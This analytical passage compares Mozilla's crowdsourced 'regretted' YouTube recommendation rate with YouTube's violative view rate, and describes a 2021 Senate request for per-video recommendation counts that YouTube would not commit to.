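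Mozilla's volunteers reported regretting 13.9 in 10,000 recommended videos. This rate measures something different from YouTube's violative view rate, though Mozilla took some reassurance from its being no higher. If 12.2% of the regretted recommendations were videos that shouldn't have been on YouTube or recommended, the volunteers reported at most about 1.7 such videos in 10,000, a tenth of the violative view rate at the time. Either they saw far fewer violating videos than other users did, or they didn't report most of the ones they saw.

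The rate cannot settle the dispute over cause either, because it combines views from recommendations with views from searches, subscriptions and links. YouTube could publish separate rates for each route, language and age group. At a Senate hearing in April 2021, Senator Chris Coons asked YouTube to commit to releasing the number of times it recommends each video, alongside the number of views, but its representative would not make that commitment.
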